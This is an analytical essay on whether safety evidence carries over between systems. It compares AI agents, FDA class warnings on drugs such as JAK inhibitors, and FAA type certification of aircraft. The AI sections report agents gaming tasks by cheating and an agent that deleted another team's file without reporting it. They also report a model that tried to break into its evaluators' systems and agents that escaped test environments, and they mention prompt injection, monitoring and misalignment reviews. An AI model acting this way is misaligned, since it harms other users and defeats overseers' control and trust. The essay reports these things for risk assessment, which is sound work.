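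Researchers haven't settled whether the internal mechanism for refusing already exists in a base model or only appears in post-training. If it already exists, a company that builds on the base model inherits part of it. Otherwise the company has to create it, and evidence that A's agent refuses well reflects post-training that only A has done. Until this is settled, B would be wise to assume that its own agent is vulnerable to the known jailbreaks of A's agent but doesn't share its refusals.

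Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a form of distillation that copies the behaviour in those answers but not the weights. The twin study comes close to testing this, because all its models learned to refuse from the same set of example answers. Models from different runs still correlated at only about 0.8, so learning from the same answers doesn't produce identical weak spots.

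What a distilled model learns also depends on which answers it sees. Suppose B trained its agent on 10,000 of A's appointment bookings. B's agent might pick up A's good habits with appointments, but if no patient in those bookings asked for opioids, it would have seen no example of A's agent refusing such a request. It would also learn from any shortcuts in the transcripts, and it wouldn't get A's permission check, which is separate software. The other firm's record is therefore useful mainly for the kinds of task in the transcripts, and a distilled model's weak spots probably depend more on its own base model.

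A hospital may not know what B's agent was built from, because B doesn't have to say. The agent's weak spots could help identify it. Chang and colleagues could pick out a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time, using break rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts. They showed this only for copies with the same kind of post-training, so the method might work less well on commercial products.

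### The same developer

Judging B's agent by B's earlier products assumes that a developer's models behave alike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched by the security company in December 2026, lets us test this assumption for one behavior, cheating. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks that they can complete by cheating and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. It has tested 20 models this way and keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

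*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
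| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI, and none of them cheated in more than 4.1% of runs. These results would be a reasonable basis for a first guess about a fifth recent OpenAI model. The three Google models average 30%, but none of them has a rate close to that. Anthropic's models fall in between, with Opus 5 cheating more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

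Chance accounts for some of this. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of Gemini 4 Neon. But chance can't explain the difference between 8% and 63%. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation and to Google's line of smaller, faster models. Google's models from a single generation are more uniform. The Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, according to Faisal, though the highest rate is still more than twice the lowest.

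Predicting Gemini 4 Neon's cheating from Gemini 3.8 Flash's would have overestimated it by a factor of eight, and predicting Opus 5.5's from Opus 5's would have overestimated it by a factor of more than three. Both errors would have been on the cautious side, but the method doesn't ensure that. A developer that changes its training enough to cut cheating by a factor of eight can presumably also change it in a way that increases cheating.

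A developer's good record on one hazard doesn't necessarily extend to others, either. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test. It may matter more than the test for cheating if an agent reads referral letters from outside the hospital.

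### The same model in a different deployment

How a hospital sets up a model may matter more than which developer made it. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families. A family is a line of related models, such as Llama or Qwen, and one developer can have more than one (Gemma and MedGemma, both from Google, count as two of the seven). A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm. Each model answered every question under six conditions, ranging from no extra information to a short explanation by clinicians that supported the right answer.

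The condition accounted for 45% of the variance in these high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. For accuracy, the shares were 43% and 9%. For dangerous overconfidence, meaning a risky wrong answer that the model gives consistently when asked again, they were 38% and 17%. Close to half of the variance in each measure came from other sources, so models of the same family could still differ greatly.

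However, much of the effect of the condition comes from an unrealistic case. With the clinicians' explanation, the average rate of high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%, but the clinicians knew the right answer when they wrote it. When the models got material from a radiology reference site, the rate was 9.6% with a simple search and 10.3% with a more elaborate one. If Wind and colleagues had tested only conditions that a hospital could set up, the condition would probably have explained much less. Their percentages describe the six conditions they chose, just as a between-system variance describes the systems somebody put in the class.

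The direction of the result is still useful to the hospital. If A's agent has a clean safety record after a year of working with complete, well-organised patient files, the files may be part of the reason. B's agent would benefit from them too in the same hospital, while A's agent might do worse in a hospital with messy files.

### The whole industry

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of cheating in cybersecurity tasks. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, under rules about what they could attack. An automated monitor looked for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives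 the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three OpenAI models, and 9.1% and 7.8% for two Anthropic models. AISI treats these as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

Five models is a small sample, even though all five cheated. If AISI had drawn them at random from a large industry, the result would still show with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of the industry's models cheat. The evidence is weaker than that because the five models came from two developers. Gray Swan's results supply much of the missing evidence. Its lowest rate was 0.8%, so all 20 of its models cheated at least once, and the same calculation gives a lower limit of 86%. A developer that says its new agent never cheats should have to produce strong evidence.

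How often the new agent cheats is much harder to predict from the industry's record. For the five models in AISI's test, the estimated standard deviation between models' rates is about 2 percentage points after subtracting variation due to chance. Under the credibility formula, the group's average then counts as much as about 200 runs of a new model. For twelve of Gray Swan's models with published rates, the standard deviation is about 21 points, and the average counts as much as about three runs. Those twelve include the best and the worst models, which exaggerates the spread, but even with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would count only as much as about six runs.

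The two estimates differ so much because AISI tested the leading models of two companies, while Gray Swan added cheaper models, models with published weights and other developers. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's test but less in Gray Swan's, which used newer models and more ordinary tasks. AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of training have a large influence on cheating. If so, a new system from a developer with unusual training methods could cheat at a rate well outside the range in either test.

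Evidence from other systems in a class can usually show that a hazard exists, because one case can be enough. AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems. That gives a hospital reason to check what B's agent does when it can't finish a task. But this inference depends on the systems sharing a cause. If A's agent had renewed the wrong prescriptions because of an error in A's own database software, that would be no reason to expect the same from B's agent.

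The second half is too strict. A hospital that relied only on the agent's own record to estimate the size of a rare hazard would have no estimate until long after it had to decide. Its first estimate has to come from some class of systems, with wide error margins if the class is as varied as Gray Swan's. Knowing only that a hazard exists is also of little use, because almost any failure is possible at some rate and the hospital needs to know whether this one justifies the cost of a nurse.

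The industry's record can also help a developer decide what to test first. In the clinical study, when the models had no extra information, 15 questions had high-risk error rates between 53% and 97%. On the question with the highest rate, 33 of 34 models chose a dangerous answer. A developer could start by testing its own system on the questions its rivals fail. This would find problems sooner than random testing, but the resulting failure rate would be too high to use as a forecast for ordinary work.

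### Choosing the class by the reason for safety

Where people who have studied a system closely can explain why it has been safe, the explanation can settle which class to use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The chapter argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and that the training process is somewhat unlikely to have produced it. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm from several kinds of misalignment.

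METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

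If they are right, a rival's model that is no more capable than Anthropic's in the relevant respects would be safe for much the same reason, even if the rival trained it quite differently. That reason would not apply to Anthropic's own next model if it is much more capable.

Anthropic had already limited how far its own evidence applied. Its *2025 pilot risk report* focused on one model, Claude Opus 4, and set out conditions under which the analysis would also cover the company's later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

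Showing that a new system has limited capabilities requires measuring an upper limit on what it can do, which is getting difficult for the strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the set was too easy to establish an upper limit. METR therefore relied partly on trends and on what it knew about earlier models to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An assessor who reuses this kind of evidence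 should expect it to go out of date quickly.

When a system is safe because of its safeguards, the safety evidence is mainly about the safeguards. AISI has tested models with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to find out what the models can do without them, and notes that the public doesn't get the models in this form. Results from such a test can be far worse than the public product's record, so a good public record is weak evidence that the model is safe without the filters. The record of the hospital's permission check also counts for B's agent, because the check is a safeguard, although a check that stopped a clumsy agent may not stop a cleverer one.

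Outsiders may also struggle to judge how good a safeguard is. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that copied the monitoring based on the public version would have been too confident in it.

Safety from trained character, meaning that a model has the ability and opportunity to cause harm but reliably doesn't, carries over least. It extends at most to models trained in the same way. Among the twins, a different order of the same post-training examples accounted for a fifth of the variance in break rates, and Gray Swan's figures for Google and Anthropic show how far one developer's models can differ. Anthropic's experience with its earlier models may be some evidence about its next one if the training stays similar, but it gives B almost no evidence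 about its own agent unless B can show that it trained the agent in the same way and got the same results.

A clean year can have all of these causes at once, and the hospital can partly separate them by looking at what the permission check stopped. Suppose the check caught all 40 bad orders that A's agent sent during the year. By the rule of three, the check misses at most 7.5% of such orders. If B's agent sent no bad orders in its 300 tests, the same rule implies that it sends them in at most 1% of tasks. If B's bad orders resemble A's, they should then get past the same check in at most about 1 in 1,300 tasks. Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence. With the 300 tests alone, the hospital could only claim that bad orders get through in at most 1 in 100 tasks.

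## Drug class warnings: when one firm's bad result counts against its rivals

If A's agent had harmed patients during its year, the hospital would have to decide how much to hold that against B. Drug regulators regularly make this kind of decision. When one company's drug is found to cause serious harm, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make rival companies put the same warning, called a class warning, on their own drugs, even if nobody has properly tested those drugs for the harm.

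### How the FDA warns about a whole class

American law lets the FDA require a change to a drug's label when the agency learns of a serious risk after approval. A risk is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, major disability, a birth defect, or an event that may need treatment to prevent one of these. Evidence of the risk can come from a trial, reports of side effects, published research or a new analysis of old data.

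The FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft that will replace guidance from 2013, describes what happens next. On the same day, the FDA writes to every company the information affects and proposes new wording. Each company has 30 days to submit a new label or a rebuttal. The FDA then negotiates with all of them until a common end date, to make the labels consistent. If it accepts one company's rebuttal, it continues the process with the others. If it can't agree with a company, it can order the change, though it expects to issue few orders. The company then has 5 days to appeal or 15 days to comply. Fines are capped at $1 million per proceeding, which is little for a successful drug, but the FDA can also seize the product.

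Companies sometimes persuade the FDA not to require a label change. Merck and Genentech objected to one about drug resistance for the antiviral drug ribavirin, and the FDA agreed that it was not warranted "at this time", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Class-Wide Rx Safety Issues Are Focus Of FDA Guidance*. But a rebuttal can be hard to write, because the FDA's letter, which normally names the source of the new information, does not do so if the source is another company's confidential data. A company may then have 30 days to answer evidence without knowing where it came from.

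The guidance doesn't define a class, so the FDA has to decide which drugs the information applies to. Often the drugs in a class share a mechanism. ACE inhibitors, for example, lower blood pressure by blocking one enzyme, and they carry a warning about harm to unborn children, whose kidneys need what that enzyme produces. Fluoroquinolone antibiotics have a common chemical core and carry a warning about torn tendons. In 2004 the FDA put the same warning about suicidal thoughts in young people on all antidepressants, which share a use but include drugs that act on the brain in quite different ways.

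### The JAK inhibitors

In 2021 the FDA extended the results of one trial to two rival drugs, and by 2026 researchers could check part of that inference.

Janus kinases (JAKs) are enzymes inside cells that pass on signals from the immune system's messengers. JAK inhibitors block these enzymes, which reduces inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the body attacks its own joints. When the FDA first approved Pfizer's JAK inhibitor tofacitinib in 2012, it required Pfizer to run a large safety trial, later known as ORAL Surveillance.

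The trial enrolled 4,362 people whose arthritis was still active despite a standard drug. All were at least 50 and had at least one risk factor for heart disease, such as smoking or high blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned 1,455 to tofacitinib at 5 mg twice a day, 1,456 to 10 mg twice a day, and 1,451 to a TNF blocker, an older kind of arthritis drug that patients inject. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. In February 2019 the researchers moved the high-dose group to the lower dose because the trial's safety board had seen more blood clots in the lungs and more deaths in that group. Median follow-up was four years.

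The trial was designed to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.8, meaning a rate 80% higher on tofacitinib than on a TNF blocker, both for heart events (heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths) and for cancer. The ratio was 1.33 for heart events, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.94, and 1.48 for cancer, with an interval from 1.04 to 2.09. Both intervals extend above 1.8, so tofacitinib failed both tests. But the interval for heart events also includes 1, so the trial did not firmly establish that patients have more of them on tofacitinib than on a TNF blocker.

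The researchers estimated that, over five years, one extra heart event would occur for every 113 patients who took tofacitinib instead of a TNF blocker, and one extra cancer for every 55. The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) cautions that, because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the difference in heart events could mean that tofacitinib causes them or that TNF blockers prevent them.

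In September 2021 the FDA required boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, on tofacitinib (brand name Xeljanz) and two other JAK inhibitors for arthritis, Eli Lilly's baricitinib and AbbVie's upadacitinib. The warnings covered heart events, cancer, blood clots and death. The FDA also restricted all three drugs to patients for whom a TNF blocker had failed or caused intolerable side effects. The FDA (2021) acknowledged that neither rival drug had been through a similar trial, but included them because they share tofacitinib's mechanism and so "may have similar risks as seen in the Xeljanz safety trial". The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2021) called this "the presumption of a class effect".

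The FDA left out two other JAK inhibitors, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, because doctors use them for blood disorders and not for arthritis or other inflammatory diseases, and it said they needed different label changes. So the FDA defined the class by both mechanism and use. Including use makes more sense if the question is what patients should do about the risk, because someone with arthritis can often take a TNF blocker instead, while a TNF blocker is no substitute for ruxolitinib in a blood disorder. If the only question were whether blocking these enzymes can cause a heart attack, it would make little sense to leave out ruxolitinib, which blocks much the same ones as baricitinib.

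European regulators also applied the risks to all JAK inhibitors for inflammatory diseases. *JAK-Inhibitoren*, from the German pharmacy news site APOTHEKE ADHOC, reports that the maker of ritlecitinib, a newer JAK inhibitor, has said the known risks are relevant to that drug too. The warnings also affect patients quite unlike those in the trial. Ackerman (2026), in *ABCs in Dermatology*, notes that the warnings still influence how doctors prescribe JAK inhibitors for eczema, although long-term data from skin patients show few new safety problems.

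### What later trials found

The FDA had also required safety trials of baricitinib, and researchers presented pooled results from two of them in June 2026. RheumLive's *Baricitinib Misses VTE Noninferiority vs TNFi in High-Risk RA* (2026) reports that the trials compared two doses of baricitinib with a TNF blocker in 3,640 people with arthritis who had at least one risk factor for clots in the veins, such as obesity or being 60 or older. The median length of treatment was about 3.7 years.

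| Outcome, compared with TNF blockers | Tofacitinib, hazard ratio (95% interval) | Baricitinib, hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 1.33 (0.91–1.94) | 1.06 (0.64–1.76) |
| Cancer, except common skin cancers | 1.48 (1.04–2.09) | 1.27 (0.85–1.89) |
| Clots | More clots at both doses | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Serious infections | More infections at both doses | 1.32 (1.04–1.68) |

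The FDA seems to have been right about clots. There were 62 in the two baricitinib groups and 20 in the TNF blocker group, which was half their combined size. The trials stopped after 82 of the 123 clots they had planned to count because more would not have changed the result, according to RheumNow's *Increased VTE Risk with Baricitinib* (2026). The trials' confidence interval just includes 1, but other studies also found a higher risk with JAK inhibitors. *Comparative Safety of JAK Inhibitors vs TNF Antagonists in Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* pooled studies of 231,967 patients and found a hazard ratio for clots of 1.26 (1.03 to 1.54). Garrett (2026), in *JAKi linked with substantially increased VTE risk in RA*, reports a Swedish registry study in which the risk nearly doubled. Even so, there would be only about one extra clot for every 250 patients who switched from a TNF blocker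 to a JAK inhibitor for a year.

However, the FDA had reason to suspect this even without tofacitinib's trial. In baricitinib's own early trials, 6 of 997 patients on the higher dose had a clot within 24 weeks, compared with none of 1,070 on placebo. If the drug made no difference, all six clots would occur in the baricitinib group only about 1% of the time. Baricitinib's label had warned about clots since the FDA approved the drug in 2018.

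The heart warning depended much more on tofacitinib's result, and the new trials didn't confirm it. Rheumatology Republic's *JAKi safety rethink after critical baricitinib study* calls this a surprise. But the finding doesn't establish that tofacitinib and baricitinib differ. Dividing tofacitinib's hazard ratio by baricitinib's gives 1.25, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.4, so tofacitinib's could be more than double baricitinib's or about a third smaller.

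The baricitinib result for cancer is not statistically significant, but it does not rule out an increased risk. The estimated hazard ratios for both drugs are above 1 and fairly close together. Combining the trials gives a hazard ratio of about 1.4, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8, but this assumes that both drugs have the same effect, which is the point in dispute. Still, someone who believed in 2021 that the drugs shared a cancer risk would have little reason to change their mind now.

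Records of ordinary patients don't settle the heart question either. *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events* (Radić, Bečić and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence published up to April 2026, just before the baricitinib results. It cites an analysis of more than 800,000 patients in which JAK inhibitors and TNF blockers had similar rates of heart events, with a hazard ratio of 0.91 (0.80 to 1.04). But in a study of baricitinib that drew on 14 data sources, the rate of heart events with baricitinib was slightly lower than with TNF blockers in one of the two largest sources and more than twice as high in the other. For upadacitinib, a comparison with a TNF blocker among higher-risk patients in one trial gave a ratio of 0.63, with an interval from 0.13 to 3.07, which is too wide to be useful.

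Radić and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the heart risk comes from the whole class or only from particular drugs. Asking about each harm separately probably helps, because drugs that share a risk of clots may not share a risk of heart attacks.

### Classes whose members differed

Statins lower cholesterol, but all of them can occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Bayer withdrew its statin, cerivastatin, in August 2001, when the FDA knew of 31 American deaths. In American insurance records, about 5 in 10,000 patients a year taking cerivastatin alone were hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis, compared with 0.4 in 10,000 taking three other statins. A warning about muscle damage is correct for the whole class, but applying cerivastatin's rate to the other three would have overestimated their risk by a factor of twelve. That could have frightened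 patients away from drugs that prevent heart attacks.

Troglitazone was the first of the glitazones, a class of diabetes drugs, to reach American patients. It caused liver failure in some of them, and its maker withdrew it in March 2000, after the FDA had found it more toxic to the liver than two newer glitazones, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. All three share a chemical core and act on the same receptor, so anyone judging by chemistry or mechanism would have wrongly expected them to be similarly toxic to the liver. The same reasoning would have been more accurate for heart failure, because glitazones make the body retain fluid through that receptor. In 2007 the FDA put a boxed warning about heart failure on both of the remaining drugs.

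Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP. Pfizer stopped a trial with about 15,000 patients in December 2006 because more people were dying on the drug than without it, 93 against 59 in the final count. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, and researchers traced those effects to something other than CETP. Large trials of three later drugs that block CETP found no excess of deaths. Two of them, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, didn't prevent heart attacks. The third, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9% in a trial of about 30,000 people.

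The comparison of stages that Steel recommends would have worked quite well here. Once researchers suspected blood pressure, a rival company could check its own drug's effect on it in a few hundred patients, long before running a trial large enough to count deaths. The rival still needed the large trial, because torcetrapib might also have killed people in some other way.

Three cases that people remember because they were surprising are weak evidence of how often drugs in a class share a harm. Winnenburg, Sorbello and Bodenreider (2015), in *Exploring adverse drug events at the class level*, tried to measure this from about 190,000 medical articles. For each drug, they calculated how much more often articles about it mentioned a given harm than articles about other drugs did. They then had a program sort the drugs in each class into two groups by that figure, and counted the harm as a class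 effect if the groups didn't differ significantly. All the statins were linked with muscle disease, but only 8 of 14 fluoroquinolones were linked with tendon injuries.

The program split the drugs into two groups in 457 of the 488 analysable combinations of drug class and harm. In the other 31, the drugs were too alike to divide. Some of the 457 may still be class effects. Antidepressants of the Prozac type, for example, split into two groups for sexual side effects, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The method is also biased towards finding class effects, because it skips any combination in which even one drug has no reported link to the harm, and because a real difference in a class of four drugs can easily fail to reach significance. It counts articles, so it doesn't measure how many patients a drug harms.

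Labels look more uniform. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) collected all boxed warnings and found them on 626 drugs in 250 classes. They report that drugs of the same class often have similar warnings, and conclude that doctors can estimate a drug's likely serious harms from its class. But they excluded drugs without a boxed warning, so their numbers can't show how many drugs in a class don't have one. They also list JAK inhibitors among the classes with shared harms, but those labels match partly because the FDA required it. Some of the agreement between labels reflects the FDA's assumptions, so it can't be evidence that those assumptions were right.

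### Why bad news travels further than good

The FDA was not sure in 2021 that baricitinib shared tofacitinib's risks, but it didn't need to be sure to require a warning. A warning is justified if *q* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the probability that the new drug shares the harm, *L* is the harm the warning would prevent if it does, and *C* is the burden the warning imposes either way.

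Suppose a warning would make 3,000 patients switch from a rival JAK inhibitor to a TNF blocker. If the rival is as harmful as tofacitinib, switching prevents about 27 heart events and 55 cancers over five years, or roughly 80 events in total. Suppose also that 5% of those who switch, or 150 people, end up with worse arthritis, and that ten such cases are as bad as one heart event or cancer. The warning then does as much harm as 15 events, so it is worth giving if *q* is above 15/80, or about 19%.

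The same threshold explains why a good result counts for less than a bad one when the FDA judges a rival drug. Suppose a similar drug had come through its trial with no sign of harm, and the rival's maker asked for a label without a warning. On these numbers, the FDA should agree only if it is at least 81% sure that the rival is free of the harm. If the evidence leaves the FDA only 50% sure, it should require the warning. The FDA would be applying the same threshold to good and bad results, so this isn't a double standard.

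Benefits carry over even less well than harms, because a drug works only if it reaches the right tissue, blocks its target strongly enough and does nothing else that cancels the benefit, while a single fault is enough to cause harm. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib improved patients' cholesterol readings as intended but did not reduce heart attacks. Regulators sometimes let part of a benefit carry over. Bayer had to show that cerivastatin lowered cholesterol, but not that it prevented heart attacks. Doctors relied on trials of other statins to infer that it did.

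The threshold depends on who takes the drug. If young eczema patients have a quarter of the trial patients' risk of heart events and cancer, the same hazard ratios produce about 20 extra events instead of 80, and *q* must be above 75%. A warning that was right for older smokers with arthritis could therefore be wrong for young people with eczema, even if the drug affects both groups' bodies in the same way.

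Over-warning can do harm. Radić and colleagues cite data showing that doctors moved from JAK inhibitors towards other drugs, even where a JAK inhibitor might have controlled the disease better. In the baricitinib trials, patients on the higher dose did better than those on TNF blockers by several measures of remission. Warnings also become less effective as their number grows, and Bindel and Seifert cite evidence that prescribers often don't follow existing boxed warnings.

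A warning can also bias the evidence that might later be used to correct it. If doctors stop giving JAK inhibitors to patients with weak hearts, heart attacks among users will fall, and the drugs will look safer in registries than they are. Only a randomised trial avoids this, but nearly five years passed between the FDA's warning and the baricitinib results. It seems sensible for regulators to require such a trial whenever they put a class warning on an untested drug, and to set a date for reviewing the warning.

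### A notice to all AI developers

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing, because it exempts research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

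These inquiries concern the two companies that came forward. The equivalent of a class warning would be a notice to every developer of similar agents, and whether to send one depends largely on why the agents got out. If one company had misconfigured its network, the fault would be specific to one product, as liver damage was to troglitazone. If training had taught the agents to finish a task by any route that works, other developers who train that way should expect the same behavior. The British test in which every model tried to cheat makes this cause plausible for the whole industry. Most likely an escape needs both an agent that tries to get out and a barrier that fails, so a rival could have agents that try to escape but barriers that hold.

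Similar incidents at two companies are better evidence of a shared cause than the FDA had when it started from a single drug. But they don't establish how common such incidents are among developers, because nobody outside the other companies knows how many have had one and kept quiet, or have looked carefully and found nothing.

A notice can still be justified if complying with it costs little. Suppose it tells developers to check whether an agent under test can reach outside systems. The check costs €50,000 and would prevent half of the €5 million in damage that a developer with the problem would otherwise cause. The notice is then worth sending if the chance that a given developer has the problem is above 2%. An order to stop all testing of agents might cost each developer €20 million, which no probability could justify unless the possible damage were far greater. The FDA made a similar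 distinction when it both warned about JAK inhibitors and made them a second choice, and the restriction on use needed much stronger grounds than the warning.

Most of the FDA's procedure would suit AI developers. The regulator would send them all the notice on the same day, and each could reply that the warning doesn't apply to it, for example because its agents run on machines with no outside connection. The regulator could leave out a developer whose model has no tools, as the FDA left out JAK inhibitors for blood disorders. The secrecy about sources would work badly, though. A drug company can add a warning to a label without knowing whose trial prompted it, but a developer can't test for a weakness unless someone tells it how the agent got out. The regulator would have to get those details from the company that had the incident and pass them on privately, since publishing them could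 help attackers.

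## Type certification: how one tested design stands for its copies and later versions

Drug regulators apply one product's bad results to others that resemble it. Aviation regulators also let good results count for other aircraft, but only those built to the same design. The tests a design has passed still count for an aircraft built to it twenty years later, but not for a rival's very similar aircraft.

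### From one design to a thousand aircraft

Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the American procedure. A company with a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the first step is to fix the certification basis, the list of requirements the design has to meet. These are normally the safety rules in force on the day of the application. If the design has a novel feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. If certification takes more than five years, the company normally has to meet a later set of rules.

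The company then builds a few specimens to test. Before presenting one to the FAA, it must show that the materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the drawings, and it may not alter the specimen between that check and the test. Without these requirements, nobody could say later which design had passed.

The flight tests for reliability last at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure only rule out failure rates above 1 in 100 hours. American and European guidance for airliners aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in about a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure. So most of the evidence must come from calculations, tests of individual parts, and analyses of which combinations of faults could bring the aircraft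 down. Engineers can rely on these because they understand the design well enough to predict how it fails, and the flight tests check some of those predictions.

If the design complies, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design and so covers every copy. The approved design includes the drawings, specifications, materials and processes, and any other data that inspectors need to judge later copies "by comparison".

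Production needs a separate approval. Only the type certificate's holder or a licensee may build the aircraft. A production certificate requires a quality system that controls drawings and suppliers, keeps out parts that don't match the design, and normally includes a test flight of each aircraft. Each new aircraft can then get an airworthiness certificate without further proof, although the FAA may inspect it to check that it matches the design. A company can sell its type certificate but can't transfer its production certificate. This difference makes sense because a change of owner doesn't affect the evidence about a design, but one company's careful manufacturing is little evidence that another company will be as careful.

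A rival that copied an aircraft's layout and hired half the engineers who designed it would still need its own certification, with tests on its own specimens. It could avoid this by licensing the design, but then it would be building the same aircraft. The FAA does accept evidence from a different user of the same product. For example, an applicant seeking approval for the engines in a surplus military aircraft can rely on the engines' service record with the armed forces.

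Regulators also pool the operating records of identical designs. Twin-engine airliners may fly far from any airport only if their engines rarely shut down in flight. The FAA measures the shutdown rate for each combination of aircraft and engine across the whole world fleet, regardless of airline. For routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, the limit is 1 shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. Some combinations are approved for such routes before they have a service record, but their makers must then track problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. A fleet exactly at the limit would have about five shutdowns in that time. Full pooling would be reckless for forty rival AI agents, but it is reasonable for copies of one engine, even though airlines don't all maintain their engines equally well.

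Evidence of a design flaw in one aircraft also applies to its copies. Makers must report serious failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them, and if the design is the cause, the FAA can order a fix for every copy.

### When a changed aircraft is still the same type

Makers keep improving their designs, so regulators must decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Under the American rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that matters for safe flight, and major otherwise. A company can make minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted before it submits any data. For a major change, it must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules.

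By default, the company has to meet the rules in force when it applies for the change, though it would usually prefer those from the original certificate, which may be decades old. Older rules can apply if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the company needs a new type certificate. The European Union's rule, point 21.A.101 of its own Part 21, has the same default and essentially the same exceptions.

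The FAA adopted this system in 2000. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that companies were designing fewer new aircraft and making more repeated changes to approved ones. According to a later FAA notice with the same title (2013), small approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original product. If each of twelve changes raises the failure rate by 10%, an increase few tests would detect, the last version fails about three times as often as the first. The FAA therefore has to judge each change together with the relevant earlier ones.

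A company can also change another company's aircraft, for example by adding a cargo door. It applies for a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original certificate plus the FAA's approval of the change. The company has to show that the door and whatever it affects are safe, but it can rely on the original certification for the rest of the aircraft. This is the closest aircraft certification comes to letting one firm build on another's safety evidence.

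### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing mounted further forward and higher than on the previous version. When the nose was high relative to the airflow, the engines tended to push it higher still. Boeing added software called MCAS, which countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

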